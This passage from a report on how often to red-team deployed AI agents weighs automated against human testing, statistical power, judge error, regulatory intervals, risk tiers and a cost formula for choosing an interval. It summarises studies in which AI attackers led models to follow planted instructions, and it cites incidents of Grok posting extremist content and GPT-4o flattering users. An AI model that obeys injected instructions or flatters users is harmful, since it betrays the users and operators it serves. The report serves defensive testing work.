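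The search looks stronger when compared with individuals. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the search beat the other two people. A company that hires one or two testers is unlikely to get the results of a crowd of hundreds.

Those results date from October 2025. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues reported that attacks from the public competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But their teams of AI agents still got seemingly robust models to follow planted instructions, and more capable attackers did better against every target.

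These results don't quite show that AI attackers have become better than human ones. The figure below 1% comes from trying existing human attacks on newer models, and people might do better if they could design new attacks for those models. The AI attackers also only had to make the target call a randomly chosen, usually harmless function unrelated to the user's request, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's external safeguards. A model might still refuse if the planted instruction were obviously harmful.

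Overall, the evidence favours using machines to search intensively once someone has defined the goal and a way to verify success, but gives much less support for letting them choose the goals.

### When is a rise in the success rate real?

Testers who repeat tests also have to account for noise in the results. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, so testers should run several sessions. The number of attempts they need depends on the size of the change they want to detect.

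Suppose the shop wants to notice if its true rate rises from 2% to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The standard approximation for the number of attempts in each round is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A slightly more careful calculation gives about 590. With the 200 attempts per round in the earlier example, the shop would notice the rise only about a third of the time. These estimates hold only if the attempts are independent. If the team runs 59 near copies of each of 10 attacks, the copies will tend to succeed or fail together, and the test will be less informative than 590 independent attempts.

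Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If the shop runs 50 separate checks a week at the 5% level, it should expect about 2.5 false alarms a week, and has a 92% chance of at least one, even if nothing has changed. It could rerun each flagged comparison with fresh attempts on both versions and alert someone only if the difference appears again. This would cut false alarms to about one every eight weeks, but it would also miss some real changes. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but the shop would need more attempts to detect the same rise.

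### How much do judge errors matter?

The calculation so far assumes that the automatic judge is always right. The appendix to *ATTCK-R* (2026) shows what happens when it isn't. The researchers compared an AI judge with human annotators on 279 responses. It wrongly flagged 9.6% of the acceptable responses and missed 14.8% of the violations. They relate the measured rate to the true one like this:

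measured rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With this judge, a true rate of 2% would be measured as about 11.1%, and a true rate of 5% as about 13.3%. The three-point rise would therefore measure little more than two points, on top of a much larger number of false positives. The shop would need about 3,300 attempts per round to detect the rise, over five times as many as before. At a true rate of 2%, about 85% of the flagged responses would be false positives, and somebody would have to read them.

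These error rates come from one judge on one kind of task. Code that checks whether money has left a test account should make far fewer errors, which is a good reason to define forbidden results as actions wherever possible. For everything else, the shop should have people label a sample of its agent's replies and measure the judge's errors against those labels.

Judge errors can also reverse a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge gave 64% and 36%, so the model that appeared more vulnerable depended on the judge. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives.

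One cause is that attacks are commonly counted as successful if the judge flags any of several responses. If the false-positive rate were 9.6% and errors were independent, ten harmless responses would have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses before believing the result.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and reports that they often give a success rate without stating what counted as success. It also compared eight of the papers' evaluators on the same 2,080 responses. In one of its examples, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. An evaluator that checks only for refusals would count that as a successful attack, but a person worried about misinformation probably wouldn't.

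### The case against continuous testing

Attack libraries go stale, as Google's saved attacks did. This is a strong objection to continuous testing that replays a fixed set of attacks, but a weaker one to testing that generates attacks against the current version and regularly adds new ones from people. Human competitions can supply new attacks fairly often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, between late 2025 and August 2026.

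A subtler problem arises when engineers train or adjust the agent using the attacks that also measure it, because the score will improve faster than the security. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same attack methods to train and evaluate Gemini 2.5, so its resistance to other methods was unknown. The shop can withhold some attacks from the engineers and replace them once they have been used for a repair. It should also bring in attackers who work differently, which is one of the best reasons to keep the human campaign.

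Alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them. A person who investigates two or three false alarms every week will probably start to skim and may miss a real one. Retesting before sending an alert and removing checks whose results never lead to action both help. The shop can also plant a known weakness in the test copy from time to time to see whether the alert goes off and how long someone takes to respond.

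Fifty checks a week, at 590 attempts each, come to 29,500 attempts. At an assumed five cents per attempt, that costs nearly $1,500 a week, not including the time needed to review the results. This would be far too much for the notes summariser, but for the payments agent, one prevented transfer could pay for years of testing. It is cheaper to run a small set of attacks on every change and save the large samples for major updates.

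These objections can all be answered, but doing so takes skilled staff. A company that buys a tool and has nobody to maintain the attacks, check the judge or read the alerts will get little from it, even if the charts look reassuring.

### The case against relying on a schedule

A quarterly campaign can leave a change untested for almost three months. If changes happen at random times, the average wait is about six and a half weeks. Faults as brief as those in Grok and GPT-4o can start and end in that time. A company that tests on a schedule should therefore also test after important changes. To do that, it needs a way to test at short notice, and automation is usually the cheapest.

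People can also prepare for a test if they know its date. Managers might postpone a risky release, tighten the filters for a week or ask the best engineers to watch the logs. The results would then reflect an unusually careful week. None of the studies above measured how often this happens. To guard against it, the team can test on an unannounced date within an agreed period and compare the agent's settings during the test with those from the weeks before and after.

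Scheduling a test secures a budget, specialists' time and a meeting at which managers have to hear the results. Testing that can happen at any time is easy to put off, especially the slow, open-ended kind that people do best.

### How the two fit together

The sensible arrangement is to give each kind of testing the work it does better. For the refund agent, the division could look like this:

| Job | Who or what does it |
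|---|---|
| Rerun old attacks after each change | Automated tests |
| Search for new ways to reach a known forbidden result | AI attacker, using more than one method |
| Check whether money moved or private data left the system | Ordinary code |
| Judge whether a reply was harmful | AI judge, with people checking a sample and all serious cases |
| Decide whether an alert is real and urgent | A person with time set aside for triage |
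| Think of new attackers, goals and kinds of harm | Scheduled human campaign |
| Build attacks that take days or cross several systems | Human campaign, with AI tools |
| Find out what the automated tests miss | Comparison of the two sets of findings after each campaign |

If testers discover the gift-card trick in January, they add gift cards to the list of forbidden results and the successful attack to the library. The AI attacker can then look for hundreds of other ways to get a gift card. From then on, the automated tests repeat the original attack after every change, and testers can use the next campaign to look for something else.

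The comparison in the last row can also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both methods have missed. Suppose the automated tests have found 20 weaknesses and the campaign finds 12, of which 8 are on both lists. The campaign has then found 8 of the automated tests' 20, or 40%. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, its 12 findings imply a total of about 30. The two methods together have found 24, which leaves about six undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Here the estimate is probably too low, because both methods tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the difficult ones.

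## How often do laws, standards and companies require testing?

Laws are unlikely to set the date of a company's next red-teaming campaign. The strictest AI laws apply to developers of the most capable models, and most of the dates in those laws are for reports and reviews. Guidance for companies that use AI is more likely to specify how often to test, but it is voluntary.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and most of the detail about timing is in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission. The chapter was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. California's *SB 53* (September 2025) covers developers that train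 models with very large amounts of computing power, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

Other texts are for a wider range of organisations. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* is guidance for companies that run AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, explains how to apply its set of controls in *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The Australian Government's *Statement 28* is part of a standard for public agencies. The payment-card industry has had its own security standard, PCI DSS, for much longer. Developers also set rules for themselves, as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026.

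The table compares the main rules in December 2026. A "framework" here is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks.

| Rule | Who it covers | Fixed interval | What else sets off a test or review | Outsider required? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | None | None listed | No | Yes |
| European Commission Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Updated report every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions; yearly framework review | Material changes to the model, its use or the evidence; serious incidents | Yes, with exceptions | Voluntary |
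| EU rules for high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as credit checks, or in products such as medical devices | None | A "substantial modification" | For some systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| State of California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Yearly framework review; summaries on internal use every three months or on another schedule | A new or "substantially modified" model | No | Yes |
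| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Yearly framework review | A new or substantially modified model | No | From January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | "Periodic" review, no number | First use; changes found by monitoring | No | Yes |
| Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of public generative AI services | Schedules for refreshing test questions | Important model updates | No | Formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it |
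| Australian Government standard | Public agencies | None for red teaming | None listed | No | Red teaming is only recommended |
| Microsoft guidance | Companies that run AI agents | Quarterly for high-risk agents, half-yearly for others | Significant changes, such as a model upgrade or new tool | No | Voluntary |
| Cloud Security Alliance controls | Companies that adopt them | Yearly independent assessment | Significant changes or emerging risks | Independent assessor | Voluntary |
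| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card payments | Yearly penetration test; scans every three months | Significant changes | For some scans | By contract |
| EU threat-led bank testing | Financial firms chosen by regulators | Every three years | Regulators can change the interval | At least every third test | Yes |
| OpenAI governance framework | OpenAI's most capable models | Decision every six months on whether to update the report; yearly framework review | An updated model, a changed risk or a serious incident | No | Self-imposed, but California obliges OpenAI to follow it |

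The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents and the White House Accord also include outside checks. Under the Accord, six AI companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

### What has to happen by the date

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The report explains why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable. Each update must be based on a full risk assessment, so the deadline leads to testing, although developers can reuse earlier results that still apply.

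For a full assessment, developers must test their safeguards under attack, match the skills of the attackers they are worried about and include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations. At that length, two rounds a year would take about 40 of roughly 250 working days, and monthly rounds would leave almost no time between them.

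Developers fill the gap with lighter tests, which can be automated. They choose what triggers these tests, such as a date, a stage of development or a new group of users, and must justify the choice. A similar arrangement suits the refund agent.

Developers that sign the Code must also use qualified outside evaluators for the full assessment. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, they must generally give some independent evaluators free access to the model so that outside testing can continue between deadlines.

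The six-month deadline has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

This last exception is a weakness because it doesn't account for attackers getting better. The developer would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think its case for safety no longer held. But it would first have to notice the problem, and a fixed date is useful mainly for finding problems that nobody has noticed.

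To qualify for the "similarly safe or safer" exception, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in safeguards that would materially raise it. But equal ability scores are weak evidence about safeguards, as the AI Security Institute's data showed, and a developer that doesn't attack the new model may not know about a difference.

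California's deadlines are less directly tied to testing. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This deadline is for reporting results and doesn't require a new test each quarter.

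The Cloud Security Alliance calls for a yearly independent assessment, with adversarial testing "where applicable". The companion *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) fits the shop's situation better because it covers companies that build products on top of models. Auditors should confirm that an independent audit takes place at least every 12 months, but the guidelines set no fixed interval for red teaming, which should happen "periodically" under one control and "regularly" under another. Auditors should also check that automated security tests run whenever engineers release software. A company could therefore pass this year's audit with a fairly old red-team report, unless the auditor asked what had changed since.

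Microsoft is unusual in specifying how often to run the attacks themselves. Its guidance suggests retesting high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months. Each round repeats the original attacks and adds any the security team has collected since, so it includes newer attacks that a fixed library would miss. However, the guidance covers automated scans, and Microsoft sells software that schedules them. A quarterly scan is infrequent for a payments agent, since a company can run the same kind of test every night. The guidance also has only two risk levels, so the shop would have to decide which one applies to its refund agent.

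PCI DSS, a more mature rule, requires companies that handle card data to carry out or commission penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change, and to scan for known vulnerabilities every three months. If the shop takes card payments, this may be the only fixed schedule for security testing that it must follow. But the tests cover the systems that store or process card data, so the shop could pass all of them even if someone can talk its agent into an improper refund.

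### What counts as a significant change

Most of the rules also require or recommend a new test or review after a significant change, so a great deal depends on what that means. The European Commission's Code has the fullest answer. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for safety. The examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
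- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss, even if it involved a similar model from another company;
- new developments that make the earlier evaluations look wrong, or much better methods of evaluation.

The last example matters most for red teaming because it covers improvements in attacks. For instance, a developer relying on a defence like those Nasr and colleagues broke would have had good reason to reassess it.

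If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. If something else prompts the assessment, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's approach to risk management far beyond current industry practice.

Developers must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine their case for safety, and a deployer could usefully do the same. The shop could record that it considers the refund agent safe enough only while the payment software enforces the $200 limit and no outsider can edit the documents the agent reads. Anyone who later changed either condition would know that the January result no longer applied, without arguing about whether the change was "significant".

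California requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Companies define "substantially modified" themselves, and large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Two developers could therefore make the same kind of update, and only one of them would have to publish a report.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment for certain changes by planning for them at the start. This makes sense for a system that keeps learning in a predictable way, but it relies on the provider's forecast being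 right.

Microsoft's guidance gives a model upgrade and a new tool connection as examples of a significant change. Microsoft also warns that new data and edited system prompts can create weaknesses, but doesn't list them as examples. A company that treated the examples as a complete list would have missed the restored instructions behind Grok's extremist posts.

The EU Code might not have caught that failure either. It covers models, although developers must consider the surrounding software as far as they can foresee it. Its four named risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers must look for other risks, but a chatbot praising Hitler for 16 hours or flattering its users for five days would not clearly require a full reassessment. Deployers therefore need a wider definition of change than any of these texts provides.

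### Rules that leave the timing open

The EU AI Act makes adversarial testing a binding duty but doesn't set how often developers must do it. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that developers should evaluate their models "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). The Act is therefore clearer about the need to test before launch than about how often to test afterwards.

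Signing the Code does not legally establish that a developer complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that only official "harmonised standards" give companies a presumption of compliance, and that the European Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Enforcement of the duties on these models began on 2 August 2026, so a developer could already face action for testing too rarely, although no binding text defines how often it must test.

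In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for uses such as education, employment and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

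Those standards will have to settle some basic questions. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and to remain so "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act defines neither term. A credit-scoring system that resists attack at launch but fails a year later has presumably not performed consistently. The provider would learn this only by testing again, but the Act's robustness and security requirements don't specify when to do so.

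Under Australia's standard, agencies "must" test how a system responds to incorrect or harmful inputs, but only "should" carry out red teaming. An agency could therefore meet the compulsory requirement with a fixed list of such inputs, without testing the system against an attacker who adapts.

The US government no longer sets a fixed interval for agencies to review their high-risk uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office required reviews at least once a year and after significant modifications. Its 2025 replacement, M-25-21, still requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, but the human reviews need only be periodic.

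China's standard for generative AI services sets schedules for refreshing the test questions so that they don't go stale, a problem most of the other requirements don't address. But testing with a question bank is closer to benchmarking than to red-teaming.

Leaving the timing open is reasonable in some respects, because legislators can't predict how quickly attacks will improve and a number in a law is hard to change. Companies may also treat a legal minimum as all they need to do. But a company required only to test "periodically" has no deadline to miss, so a regulator would have to argue about what was reasonable, probably after something had gone wrong. The EU Code is a workable compromise because it combines a fixed deadline with a duty to act sooner, and the Commission can update it more easily than a law.

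### What developers have promised

OpenAI's framework is its public summary of how it follows the EU Code, and also the document that California requires. Its wording is softer than the Code's in several places. The Code requires developers to provide an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies, but OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report once every six months. OpenAI also adds the word "materially" to the Code's exception for models whose abilities have not changed. It says it "may from time to time" run the lighter tests that signatories must run at trigger points, and that it "may" consult outside experts, which the Code generally requires for full assessments.

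These differences don't show that OpenAI tests less than the Code requires, because companies often write cautiously in public documents and OpenAI may do much more in practice. But the wording matters legally, because California requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. It is much harder to show that a company has violated a framework that says it "may" test than one that promises a test every six months. The law therefore gives developers some incentive to be vague, although it also requires them to describe their approach and forbids false statements about whether they follow it.

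OpenAI also has a *Preparedness Framework*, which it describes as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The April 2025 version based its requirements mainly on a model's level of ability. A model that reached the "High" level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

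OpenAI's testing of its Astra model is a recent example of this kind of trigger. The company first judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations, and concluded that Astra had reached that level. The first judgment prompted this work, rather than a calendar date. Such a trigger works only if the first assessment is good enough to raise the suspicion.

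OpenAI now also reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for each stage, from isolated environments during research to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for an earlier check, requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reviewing a model before staff can use it is sensible, because it can have access to code and company systems long before a customer sees it.

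Anthropic and Google DeepMind at first tied new assessments to advances in their models. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for one after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which includes efficiency gains, or after six months' worth of further tuning. In its framework from the same year, Google aimed for one at every sixfold increase and every three months of tuning progress. Both companies have since rewritten these rules. In February 2026, Anthropic promised risk reports every three to six months. Google's 2025 revision dropped the earlier numbers and promised regular evaluations.

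### Do the numbers rest on evidence?

None of these texts gives evidence for its interval. Microsoft only calls its figures a "reasonable starting cadence". The European Commission's Code doesn't explain why developers should update their reports after six months rather than four or nine, and neither California nor the Cloud Security Alliance explains its choice of a year. Anthropic and Google faced much the same risks in 2024 but chose different intervals. The intervals seem to follow the business calendar, which is convenient for budgets and meetings but isn't particularly connected to how quickly test results go out of date.

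The requirement to test after a change does far more to catch short-lived faults than testing every three months instead of six. Suppose a fault appears at a random time and lasts five days, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did for some users. A one-day test each quarter has about a 5.5% chance (5 in 91) of falling within those five days, and a test every six months has less than a 3% chance. For a fault that lasts 16 hours, like Grok's, even a quarterly test has less than a 1% chance.

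Fixed dates are better suited to gradual changes, such as improvements in attackers. A six-month interval roughly matches the time open models have recently taken to reach the hacking skills of leading closed ones, although nothing in the Code's text shows that this was intended. With a yearly interval, attackers could have a much stronger open model for months before anyone tested against it. The yearly intervals in the table are therefore hard to defend for a system that could do serious harm, unless the company also tests when such a model appears.

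Even an arbitrary interval has some value, because a manager or auditor can easily see that a quarterly test is a month late but would struggle to prove that a test due "regularly" is late. Companies should therefore treat these intervals as the longest they can wait between tests, not as evidence that a result remains valid until the next test is due.

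## How should the testing interval depend on risk?

A company that finds the published intervals arbitrary can work out its own by estimating how often new weaknesses appear in a system and how much harm each one does until somebody fixes it. Those estimates also largely determine the system's risk tier, so it makes sense to start there.

### What should place a system in a tier

Risk depends mostly on what the system has permission to do, whether anyone can reverse its actions, how much content it reads from strangers, how many people it affects, how sensitive its data is and how quickly it changes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, has a similar list and separates the factors that make a failure worse from those that make one more likely. An agent that can change a database can do more damage than one that can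 only read it. An agent that reads the open web is more likely to encounter a planted instruction than one that reads only documents from trusted colleagues.

The table applies the six criteria to the three example systems, with some details added for illustration.

| Criterion | Notes summariser | Refund agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reads transcripts and writes notes | Looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $200 | Moves money between company accounts |
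| Reversibility | Staff can correct a note but can't take back a leak | The shop rarely recovers a refund, but each one is small | A wrong transfer may be large and hard to recover |
| Strangers' input | Little, unless outsiders join the meeting | Every customer message | Some, if it reads suppliers' invoices |
| People affected | Those at the meeting | Any customer | The whole company and those it owes money |
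| Sensitivity of data | Occasional confidential remarks | Names, addresses and orders | Account details and balances |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fast, with frequent edits to policies and prompts | Slow, if managers approve each change |
| Tier | Low | Medium | High |

Companies also need a rule for combining the criteria, because an average can hide a serious danger when the other features are harmless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) therefore scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and puts it in the top tier if it scores 3 on any of them. In one example, a decision-support tool averages only 1.42, which would normally be low, but it goes into the top tier because such tools may handle regulated medical or financial data.

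This rule is safe, but it does little to separate agents by risk. Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent and put four in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom. Under their rubric, the notes summariser would probably be medium risk because it handles confidential data, and the refund agent would be high risk because it deals with the public. The refund agent would then share a tier with the payments agent, although the first can lose $200 at a time and the second could lose millions. A better rule for setting test intervals would let a single criterion decide the tier only when the harm would be both severe and hard to undo.

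The scores also depend on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric gives the highest authority score to agents that can fully execute transactions. They describe transaction agents as making payments, so by that wording their sample transaction agent should get the highest score, but it gets the lowest and ends up in the middle tier.

It is easy to overestimate how reversible a harm is. Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, one criterion for adding new uses of AI to the high-risk category is whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Companies should be similarly strict. Engineers may repair the shop's order lookup within an hour, but they can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

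A company can also assign tiers to separate actions within one system. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, did this with an agent that handles IT support requests. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not act on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the arrangement works. The idea would still suit the refund agent, because the shop could test refunds far more heavily than questions about opening hours.

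### Calculating the cheapest interval

Engineers have long had to decide how often to check equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a standby generator. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model, by Barlow and colleagues. In this model, each check has a fixed cost, and so does each day that a failure goes undiscovered. Checking more often raises inspection costs but shortens the time that failures stay hidden. The best schedule has the lowest total cost.

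A hidden weakness in an AI system poses much the same problem. The calculation needs six quantities:

- L is the number of new weaknesses that appear per year.
- h is the expected harm, in dollars, from leaving one weakness in place for a year.
- C is the cost of a campaign.
- d is the probability that a campaign finds a given weakness.
- r is the time needed for repair, in years.
- T is the interval between campaigns, in years.

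A weakness that appears at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next campaign. If each campaign has an independent chance d of finding it, the team needs 1/d campaigns on average, which adds (1/d − 1) further intervals. The average time from appearance to repair is therefore:

mean exposure = T × (1/d − 1/2) + r

The company pays for 1/T campaigns a year and suffers harm from L new weaknesses, so its total cost is:

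yearly cost = C/T + L × h × [T × (1/d − 1/2) + r]

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the company spends as much on campaigns as it loses while weaknesses wait for discovery, which gives:

T = √(C ÷ [L × h × (1/d − 1/2)])

Kaio and Osaki's version, which allows for inspections that sometimes miss a failure, gives the same formula when the failure rate is constant and inspections take no time. Their model stops when the first failure is discovered, but here new weaknesses keep appearing and repairs take time.

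In the following example, a campaign costs $20,000 and finds half of the weaknesses present. These figures and all the others in the table are invented.

| System | New weaknesses a year (L) | Harm per weakness per year (h) | Cheapest interval | Yearly spending on campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes summariser | 0.5 | $20,000 | About 14 months | $17,000 |
| Refund agent | 1 | $200,000 | About 3 months | $77,000 |
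| Payments agent | 2 | $1,000,000 | About 30 days | $245,000 |

For the payments agent, for instance, 20,000 ÷ (2 × 1,000,000 × 1.5) is about 0.0067, and its square root is about 0.082 years, or 30 days.

The square root means that the interval shrinks more slowly than the harm grows. If harm rises a hundredfold, the cheapest interval becomes only ten times shorter, so by this reasoning the system needs ten times as many campaigns. Halving an interval doubles the number of campaigns but saves only half of the remaining waiting time, so the halved interval becomes the cheapest only when the harm is four times as large.

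The square root also makes the result fairly insensitive to bad guesses. If the shop underestimates the harm by a factor of four, it will test half as often as it should, and its combined cost of campaigns and undiscovered weaknesses will be 25% above the minimum. That is tolerable given how uncertain the inputs are. Kaio and Osaki found something similar in a numerical example, where three simpler schedules each cost at most 0.5% more than the optimal one. The shop can therefore round its interval to a quarter or a month.

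The company can also use the formula to choose between a cheap campaign and a thorough one. A $40,000 campaign would reduce total cost, compared with the $20,000 campaign that finds half of the weaknesses, only if it found more than 80% of them. This break-even point is the same for all three systems because L and h cancel out.

### The effect of slow repairs

Repair time can account for most of the exposure, but it doesn't appear in the formula for T because testing more often doesn't make engineers work faster. Suppose repairs to the payments agent take 90 days and a campaign runs every 30 days. A weakness then goes undiscovered for about 45 days and takes another 90 to repair, so repair makes up about two thirds of the 135 days.

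If the company tests twice as often, it removes about 22 days of exposure and reduces expected harm by around $122,000 a year, but spends an extra $245,000 on campaigns. Halving the repair time instead removes 45 days and reduces expected harm by about $247,000 a year. The company should therefore be willing to spend almost $247,000 a year on faster repairs before it pays for any extra campaigns.

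Classic maintenance models can obscure the importance of repair time. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* assumes in its standard model that engineers replace a failed part as soon as they discover the failure. That may be reasonable for a spare pump, but many weaknesses in AI models have no quick fix. A company should therefore measure how long its repairs take before it shortens its testing interval.

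### What happened when banks had more frequent examinations

The formula assumes that more frequent testing reduces harm. The AI studies described so far don't establish this, since none varied the testing interval for otherwise similar products. Bank supervision provides better evidence because US law has created something close to an experiment.

US regulators must send examiners to a bank at least once every 12 months. The examiners assess matters such as its capital, loans and management, and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. Small banks, as measured by total assets, qualify for an 18-month cycle instead if they have good ratings and enough capital and meet a few other conditions.

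Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the size limit to estimate the effect of more frequent examinations. They studied well-rated banks between 1994 and 2012 that met every condition for the longer cycle except, in some cases, the limit on assets. A bank just below the limit should be much like one just above it, except that it is examined less often. The limit also rose from $250 million to $500 million during the period, which helped them separate the effect of examination frequency from other effects of a bank's size. They needed this design because regulators examine troubled banks more often, so a simple comparison of banks by number of examinations would make frequent examinations look useless or even harmful.

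Banks just below the size limit went about 98 days longer between examinations, less than the six-month difference in the law. When the interval was 100 days shorter, the share of loans in serious arrears fell by 0.64 percentage points, from an average of about 1%. Return on equity, a measure of profit, rose by 1.68 percentage points, from an average of about 12%. Three years after a bank's size determined its examination cycle, the effect on profit had disappeared, but the share of loans in serious arrears was still 0.43 percentage points lower. An ordinary regression, which did not use the size limit, found almost no effect.

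These effects are surprisingly large, which calls for a little caution. A change of about three months in the timing of a visit appears to have prevented more than half of the bad loans at a typical bank. But the results held when Rezende and Wu changed their statistical model and when they looked only at national banks, although the effect on profit was then less certain. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compared similar banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The banks that received more attention made safer loans without growing more slowly or earning less. Both studies support the view that closer supervision reduces risk, but only Rezende and Wu studied its frequency.

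Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, objected that an early version of Rezende and Wu's paper studied small US banks and could not be generalised to large banks or other countries. Rezende and Wu also warn against applying their results to banks far from the size limits, and AI systems differ even more from the banks they studied. Examiners can also order a bank to change, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that power from the effect of their advice. A red team may therefore achieve much less if nobody has to act on its findings.

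The law has since let more banks go longer between examinations. In 2018 the limit for the longer cycle rose from $1 billion to $3 billion, and regulators said the change "should not appreciably increase" the risk that these banks would deteriorate or fail (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). In September 2026 the limit rose to $6 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026), regulators will continue to monitor these banks remotely between visits. Rezende and Wu's results suggest that a longer interval has a drawback, but they did not weigh it against the savings for banks and examiners.

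AI companies should not copy the 12- or 18-month interval, because a change to an AI system can invalidate a test result within hours, whereas what examiners learn about a bank stays useful for roughly six to twelve quarters, or less if the bank is in trouble. But companies could still set different intervals for different harms, as bank regulators do. The FDIC's *Examination and Visitation Frequency* sets separate cycles, generally two to six and a half years long, for checking whether banks follow consumer-protection rules. Similarly, the shop could test its agent for improper refunds every quarter and for rude replies once a year.

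According to the study, the most frequently tested systems within a company will often have the worst records because managers send the testers where they expect trouble. A manager who compares the systems might therefore wrongly conclude that testing achieves nothing.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The inputs are hard to estimate. An organization that tests repeatedly will eventually find most of the weaknesses its tests can detect, so its count of new findings per year is a fair estimate of L. It can estimate d by planting known weaknesses or by comparing the findings of two teams. The harm, h, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on both how likely somebody is to exploit the weakness and the resulting loss. A sensible manager would try a low and a high value of h and see whether the recommended interval changes from monthly to quarterly or from monthly to never.

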